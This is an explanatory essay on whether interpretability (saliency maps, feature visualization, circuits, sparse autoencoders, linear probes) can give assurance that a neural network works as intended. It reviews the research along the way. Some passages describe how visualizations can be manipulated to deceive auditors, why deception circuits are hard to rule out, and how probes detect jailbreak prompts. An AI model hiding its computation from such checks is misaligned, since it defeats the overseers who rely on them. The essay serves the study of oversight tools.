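# Interpretability of neural networks as a means of assurance

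## What assurance means, and what looking inside a network must show

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to understand what happens inside a neural network. It is appealing partly because a hospital or company wants to know whether a network will do its job before relying on it, and test scores show this only for cases like those in the test. Assurance means justified confidence that a system behaves as intended, which people gain by monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use. How much assurance interpretability can provide depends on what researchers would have to find inside the network.

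### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a chest X-ray, and the output a score for pneumonia. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The results go on to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations, and those differ for every X-ray.

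A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error of the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction from the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. One can also take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how much the output would change if, for example, one pixel were slightly brighter. Many saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an input said to matter most, come from that calculation.

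Anyone with a neural network's file can print every weight and activation, but the numbers are unlabeled. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary "dense" network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

### The 2019 call

In May 2019 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hosted a workshop on machine-learning safety. The workshop's call, *Safe Machine Learning*, divided the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had proposed that division in 2018, in the first post of a safety blog at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Specification means defining what a system is for, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance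 means "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation".

The call listed interpretability under assurance, alongside monitoring, privacy and interruptibility (whether people can still safely shut a system down). The question for interpretability was how to determine, before large-scale deployment, whether a system is working as intended, "even when we do not have a formal specification" of what it should do. A gloss equated "as intended" with well specified and robust. Answering the question therefore also requires checking the work done in the other two categories, specification and robustness, even without a written standard to check it against.

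Monitoring, in the call's sense, means watching large systems to see whether they perform well, and diagnosing and fixing what goes wrong. This can be done after problems appear, whereas the interpretability question has to be answered before wide use. Verification, which the call put under robustness, means checking whether a system has a property that people have stated. Its most ambitious form requires a great deal of mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) aims for quantitative guarantees by combining a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Where nobody can write the specification down, a person has to look at what the network computes and recognise whether it is acceptable.

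Other bodies define assurance differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes it to mean that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. On that definition an interpretable system automatically has assurance, whether or not understanding it gives grounds for relying on it. The engineering standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019) starts from claims about a system, which people support with argument and evidence. Under the standard, an explanation of a network is one piece of evidence among others, and people can ask how strong a claim it supports.

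Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 5 papers on interpretability among the 35 accepted by the workshop, compared with 14 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. Yet a panel on overlaps between the research areas judged that progress in interpretability is useful for all safety problems. This was expert opinion, and one of the panellists, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, had argued much the same in her invited talk that morning. The panels also included a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones.

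### A pneumonia detector and its shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, then tested them on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from other hospitals. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the highest AUC, 0.931, on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from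 Indiana.

The high score came from a difference between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing where an image came from revealed a good deal about the likely diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The combined network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images by themselves and 0.733 on NIH images.

Zech and colleagues also trained separate networks to identify the hospital an image came from, and these were right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This shows that the images contain the information, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. Better evidence for that comes from an experiment with training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on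 images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the direction is clear. The networks relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of pneumonia.

Testing at outside hospitals exposed all this. If the buyers of such a detector had no outside X-rays, only the trained network and a tool for looking inside it, a map of the image regions that most influenced the network's output might have helped. On some images, the network that identified hospitals responded to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the frame, and a map highlighting that spot would have raised suspicion. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough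 to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A map could therefore have highlighted the lungs while the network was picking up traces of the scanner or of image compression there.

The tool would therefore have to reveal which property of a region the detector used, and the person using the tool would have to know that this property was unrelated to disease. That person could easily lack this knowledge. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and the researchers learned why only by reviewing the images manually. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours.

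### From explanation to confidence

The call posed its question without setting out how understanding would lead to confidence. The steps below are a reconstruction and not its wording. Someone who looks inside a network, sees nothing wrong and concludes that it will behave as intended relies on four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful: it reflects what the model computes, and it changes when that computation changes.
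2. People read it correctly: the meaning they give to it is true of the thing it explains.
3. It has enough coverage: it accounts for the part of the computation that matters to the behaviour in question.
4. The tool transfers: having worked where its makers checked it, it also works on new inputs, on new models and in real use.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a system that used only those two could produce similar scores, and the simple model would then be wrong about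 how it works.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Calculations with the variable would predict the model's output correctly, but the label would be incomplete.

Their paper, from the company Guide Labs, sets five conditions for an interpretable model, and these come close to the premises above. The most exact is agreement. Suppose that someone alters a word of the input or an internal variable. Let Δ be the change this causes in the model's score for some output, and Δ′ the change that the explanation predicts before anyone runs the altered model. Agreement requires

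|Δ − Δ′| ≤ ξ

for a set tolerance ξ. Two more conditions support it. The variables must take part in the computation, and the alterations must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for, since its response to something wholly unfamiliar reveals little about its ordinary working. These three amount to a strict version of faithfulness. The other two are accurate labels, which is correct reading, and coverage, for which Madsen and colleagues use a number: the smallest fraction of the prediction that the labelled variables must account for, with the remainder stated openly. Nothing on their list requires a tool that worked on one model to work on the next, so transfer needs evidence of its own.

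### Finding a fault and ruling one out

How much coverage an investigator needs depends on the claim. To find a fault, one good lead is enough. If a map shows a bright spot over the metal token, the investigator can cover the token, run the network again and see whether the score changes. If it does, the fault is real, no matter how much of the network remains unexplained. The map need not be fully faithful, because the experiment checks the lead independently and a false lead only wastes time.

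Showing that no fault exists is far harder, because it means ruling out every place the fault could be and every form it could take. Covering the token on every X-ray would not have stopped a network from recognising the hospital, since most of the image also identified it. Errors in the explanation now matter too. Rudin points out that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* discusses the difficulty of ruling out deception circuits, parts of a model that would produce deceptive behaviour. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but "rigorously proving the absence" of such circuits seems incredibly hard, because a search that found nothing may have missed them.

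The call's question is mostly of this harder kind. "Working as intended" is a claim about everything the system will do.

### Building models to be legible

Rudin argued at the workshop and in her paper that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. By "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the first. It cannot be perfectly faithful, because a perfect imitation would be identical to the original, and the original would then have been readable already. A readable model is its own explanation, so faithfulness and full coverage are automatic. But readability doesn't guarantee that people will read the model correctly or that it will transfer to new settings. A readable rule learned at one hospital can fail at another, though its users have a better chance of seeing why.

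Rudin calls the standard objection that interpretable models must predict less accurately a myth. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. Using records from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a rule that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On those records, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought significant improvements. She suggests a possible legal rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

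She also discusses the X-ray study, and argues that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed the problem. This is plausible for an interpretable model if its readable terms had included something like the type of scanner. It is doubtful for an explained model, because traces of the hospital were spread so widely across the image.

Little of this evidence applies to language models, which take raw text as input and perform tasks that no three-line model could do. The most capable systems are dense networks that developers train first and try to explain afterwards. This is the obvious reply to Rudin, and since 2025 two groups have tested how far it holds.

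Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The sparsest kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar quality. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Being able to read the circuits helped to expose a fault. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, which implied that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, both in that model and in comparable dense models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*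 (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

Guide Labs settled for less legibility but sacrificed much less to get it. *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the company's language model in February. The model passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts just before it outputs each word, so the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and an unexplained remainder. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The penalty for adding the concept layer also stayed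 small and constant as they scaled up the model, which supports Rudin's side of the argument. However, the layer makes up only 4% of the model. The rest is a large network that determines how strongly each concept applies, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand all of it.

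## Saliency maps and feature visualization: do the pictures show what the network does?

Explanations of trained image classifiers are often pictures. A saliency map explains the classifier's response to a single image, while a feature visualization is a synthetic image computed to activate one unit of the network as strongly as possible. These pictures often look convincing, and for years researchers judged them mainly by eye.

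### Computing a saliency map

Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia, given an image x. The plain gradient assigns each pixel the value

∂S/∂x,

the score's sensitivity to that pixel. These maps tend to be noisy. They also suffer from saturation: once a feature has pushed the score about as high as it will go, small changes to the feature stop mattering and its gradient falls towards zero, even though the score depends on it. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

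x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, fades it gradually into the real image and adds up the gradients along the way:

(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

The values in the finished map sum to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline.

Guided Backprop calculates the gradient backwards through the layers as usual, but sets negative values to zero at each neuron. This gives a crisp outline. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a set of coarse grids, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values, which produces a blurry heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM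 maps together. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the developers of these methods had not evaluated them quantitatively. They had no correct map to compare theirs with.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the correct map is. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. In separate runs, they randomized a single layer and left the others trained. They randomized Inception v3, which recognizes objects in photographs, in 17 stages. The other networks included small ones for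 handwritten digits and clothing, and an Inception v4 trained on X-rays of children's bones.

They compared the maps before and after in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which check whether both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance. One kept the signs of the values and the other ignored them. The other two comparisons used SSIM, a standard index of visual similarity, and the edge directions in each part of the map.

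The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When they were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

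Another test trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of networks trained on the true labels. But on a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps still traced the digit, though many of their values changed sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones.

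Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that Guided Backprop's map did not change at all, however much of the network they randomized. They withdrew this claim in a 2020 correction. The method is insensitive to the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers does distort its map. Even then, the map from a completely random network looks a lot like the input image. The failure is less extreme than first reported, but it still matters because the higher layers are where a network combines simple patterns into the thing it is classifying.

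An edge detector, which involves no network and no training, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from Guided Backprop. The edges in a photograph of a bird outline the bird, so people can easily mistake them for evidence that the network relied on the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding neurons are active. That pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area and different at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

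### Why the outline survives

A network with two input pixels illustrates how gradient times input behaves. Its score is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the image is x = (0, 4), one black pixel and one bright one. With weights (3, 2), the gradient is also (3, 2). Changing the weights to (−5, 1) changes the gradient map completely, to (−5, 1), but gradient times input only changes from (0, 8) to (0, 4). When these last two maps are rescaled to the same range, as in the 2018 experiments, they are identical and look like the image itself, with one black pixel and one bright one. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same values as gradient times input, because the gradient of this function is the same everywhere. If the second weight had become −1 instead, the map would have been (0, −4), with the sign reversed but the outline intact.

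Both maps are technically correct, because the black pixel contributes nothing to the score under either set of weights and the values add up to the score exactly. But the maps mostly show where the image is bright. They don't show that w₁ changed from 3 to −5, which would matter a great deal for an image with a bright first pixel.

### The objection to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images confounds the test. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. A random network may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were sensitive to differences between the networks.

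They therefore designed tasks in which they knew the correct map and expected a random network to give a different one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. For the trained networks, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, while the maps from random networks looked different.

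This undermines the general claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network. A failed test applies only to the combination of method, network and task tested, as Chaszczewicz also concludes. Yona and Greenfeld still accept the test's principle that a method independent of the model is useless for debugging it. They worry that the test is too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods pass when researchers choose the task carefully. Even so, on an ordinary photograph with one central object, a plausible map from Guided Backprop is poor evidence that the network has learned anything, because randomizing the network's upper layers barely changes the map.

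Researchers still use the test, and have since applied it to sparse autoencoders, but interpret it more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces the visual similarity index with two other measures, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that scores can stay high simply because the structure of the input survives randomization from the top. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

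### Cues that nobody suspects

The task in the pneumonia case was to discover that a detector relied on traces of the hospital when nobody had thought of that possibility. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created faults of this kind by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They trained other networks on knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

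For the hand X-rays with tags, the researchers compared maps from four methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity index, unrelated images score close to 0, and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity. Maps from the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a person who suspected the tag could have found support in them. However, maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. The methods partly marked the tag whether or not the network used it. With the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

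People who do not suspect the tag may only examine images without one, and no map can highlight a tag that is absent. They would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. On these images, Guided Backprop gave very similar maps for faulty and sound networks (0.75). The other three methods gave less similar ones (0.35 to 0.39), but a hospital with one network could not see this difference, because it has no sound network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and holds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, but it has the same limitation because it also evaluates them by comparing faulty models with sound ones.

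In the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, also rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who received neither an explanation nor a warning about misleading cues gave a faulty model a median rating of 4. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the model. Warned participants with SmoothGrad maps also gave the faulty model a median of 3, compared with 4 for a sound one. The only group to reject the faulty model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

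### Newer models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five saliency methods on 11 vision models, including transformers with up to 303 million parameters, and found that larger models did not reliably give better maps. They scored each map by taking its highest-ranked pixels, as many as there were in the region an expert had marked, and measuring what fraction fell inside that region. On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, no combination of model and method scored above 0.033. The marked regions averaged 1.4% of the image, so randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.014. Yet one of the best-scoring models, DenseNet-121, detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.86.

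A low score of this sort can mean either that the map is unfaithful or that it correctly shows the network relying on something outside the diseased area. Cedro and Chlebus think the second explanation is likely for some of their models, but their measure cannot distinguish between the two.

A more direct check is to remove the parts of the input that a method rates as important. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, applied this check to words instead of pixels, using two open language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Earlier versions of the check favoured methods that kept more words, so Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number. They then measured how far the model's predictions shifted when the highly rated words were removed. For one model, the plain gradient, gradient times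 input and integrated gradients all beat random scores, at 0.864 to 0.878 against 0.779. For the other, they did no better than random scores, at 0.490 to 0.499 against 0.499. When Huang and Chan instead kept the highly rated words, the three methods beat random scores on both models. In both tests, though, the methods had an advantage only when the scores marked more than half of the words for keeping or removal.

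Agreement between several methods does not prove that they are right either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several ways of scoring a model's internal features with the effect of altering those features directly. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean a closer match to the measured effects. These methods share much of their mathematics, so they can make the same errors.

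### Drawing what a unit responds to

Feature visualization drops the individual image and asks what a unit of the network detects in general. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation a(x), searching for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets its weight. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) presents the version without a penalty, which fails in practice. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that it produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but never occurs in real life. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step so that only patterns robust to these changes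 survive. They can also confine the search to images that resemble real photographs, but then it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the constraint.

In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues applied the method throughout GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. The pictures suggested that early layers detect edges and that later layers build these into textures, patterns and parts of objects.

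Individual pictures were easy to misread. One appeared to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated a varied set of images for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. A real photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the unit. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single label would have been correct. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

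### When the picture and the behaviour differ

The method also assumes that a unit responds to the synthetic picture much as it responds to real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that a network can be built to make this false. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, with a detector that distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. In one example, the circuit passed on the signal of a unit that recognises feathers when the input was a photograph, but the signal of a different unit when it was a visualization, so the feather unit's picture showed a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle use such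 tricks to deceive an outside auditor.

They then examined an unaltered Inception-V1. Its last layer has one unit for each class, so the researchers knew what each unit was supposed to detect. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. They set the similarity between photographs of the same class at 1 and between photographs of different classes at 0. On this scale, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat, but the mismatch extended into layers where units supposedly detect parts of objects.

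Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest is generally not enough to predict its other values. For instance, x and x¹⁰ have the same highest and lowest points on the interval from 0 to 1, but at 0.7 the first equals 0.7 and the second about 0.03. The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler families of functions. Visualizations may still often be informative about the networks people actually train, but the proof rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using them, always alongside real images, to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm a hypothesis or for audits by anyone who did not train the network.

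## Circuits and sparse autoencoders: how much of a network can be explained?

A picture of what one unit responds to does not show how the network produces that response, which research on circuits tries to explain. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. If researchers could divide an entire network into circuits and understand each one, they would have the coverage needed to rule out a fault.

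### The car detector

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit that detects cars in an image classifier. Some neurons respond to windows and others to wheels. A neuron in a later layer combines their signals and responds most strongly when windows appear above wheels. Amodei retells the example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as an early success of the field. The example is appealing because anyone can check the explanation against the weights that connect the neurons.

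The approach works only if each neuron has one meaning. Many have several, such as the unit described earlier that responded to cats, foxes and cars. If a "wheel" neuron also responds to dogs, its connection to the car neuron no longer has a clear interpretation. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found a few readable neurons, but according to Amodei the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Larger parts are no easier to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads, which move information between words, also respond to unrelated things, and that whole layers seem too coarse a unit.

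### Three features in two numbers

The leading explanation is superposition: networks store more features than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three features, "car", "cat" and "snow". It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87).

Later layers can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results) and replacing negative values with zero. A picture containing only a cat produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is 1 with the cat direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, and the negative values become 0, so the three features remain distinguishable. But a person looking only at the first activation couldn't tell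 cat from snow, because it is −0.5 for both.

This works as long as the features rarely occur together. A picture of a car and a cat produces (0.5, 0.87), and each feature then measures 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if the picture were empty. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and most features are absent from most inputs, so a network can store many features with little interference.

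### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone, without anyone naming the features beforehand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let h be the activations of one layer. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

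where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h, often 16 to 64 times as long, and each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

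‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly.

An ideal SAE for the example above would turn the cat's activations into z = (0, 1, 0) and rebuild them exactly. With a car and a cat together, the same SAE would produce z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuild only half of the original activations, leaving the other half unexplained.

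A real SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Researchers usually have another language model read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a short label for it instead.

### Counting features

According to Amodei, Anthropic used SAEs in 2024 to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. At least some of these features affected the output. When researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. The estimate is rough because nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts.

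Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with room for exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common.

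An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well but recover few of the underlying features. Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. This is a problem for assurance, because a feature involved in a rare fault may be rare itself. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in language, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

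### Readable features from random networks

Readable labels do not prove success either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind the randomization tests for saliency maps to SAEs. Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature and used it to judge whether words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

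The control scored near chance. The randomized models scored much closer to the trained models than to the control, and for the largest model, the trained and randomized results overlapped. The difference between trained and randomized models was clearer at the smallest sizes.

One possible reason is that text already contains many features that rarely occur together, and that a random network preserves this structure. Multiplying the activations in the earlier example by a random matrix would turn the directions for car, cat and snow into three other directions, which an SAE could still find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

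The trained and randomized models had different kinds of features, however. One feature in a randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "small", while one in the trained model responded to various phrases about economic development. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in randomized models they still responded to only one or a few. The labelling scores did not reflect this difference because they measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and a label can do that even if the network has learned nothing.

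In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one. It also did about as well at changing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French (0.73 against 0.72). Directions can still change a good deal within that limit, so these results are less damning than they sound. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training does improve SAEs, but the usual scores are poor evidence that they have found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

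### A simpler tool for one question

A linear probe starts from a property that people choose in advance, such as harmful intent. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property and train a simple classifier on them:

score = w·h + b.

Here h is again the activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the property as present. Like an SAE feature, w is a direction, but it is learned from labelled examples.

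In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detected harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because if the features matched the model's own concepts, a classifier using only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals.

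The linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this did not test whether SAEs give a complete account of the activations. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier restricted to a few features might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had also considered several other disappointing results.

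Marks's objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to another experiment. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, which combines all the active features. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar test data, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar data. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered for recognizing harmful requests in new forms.

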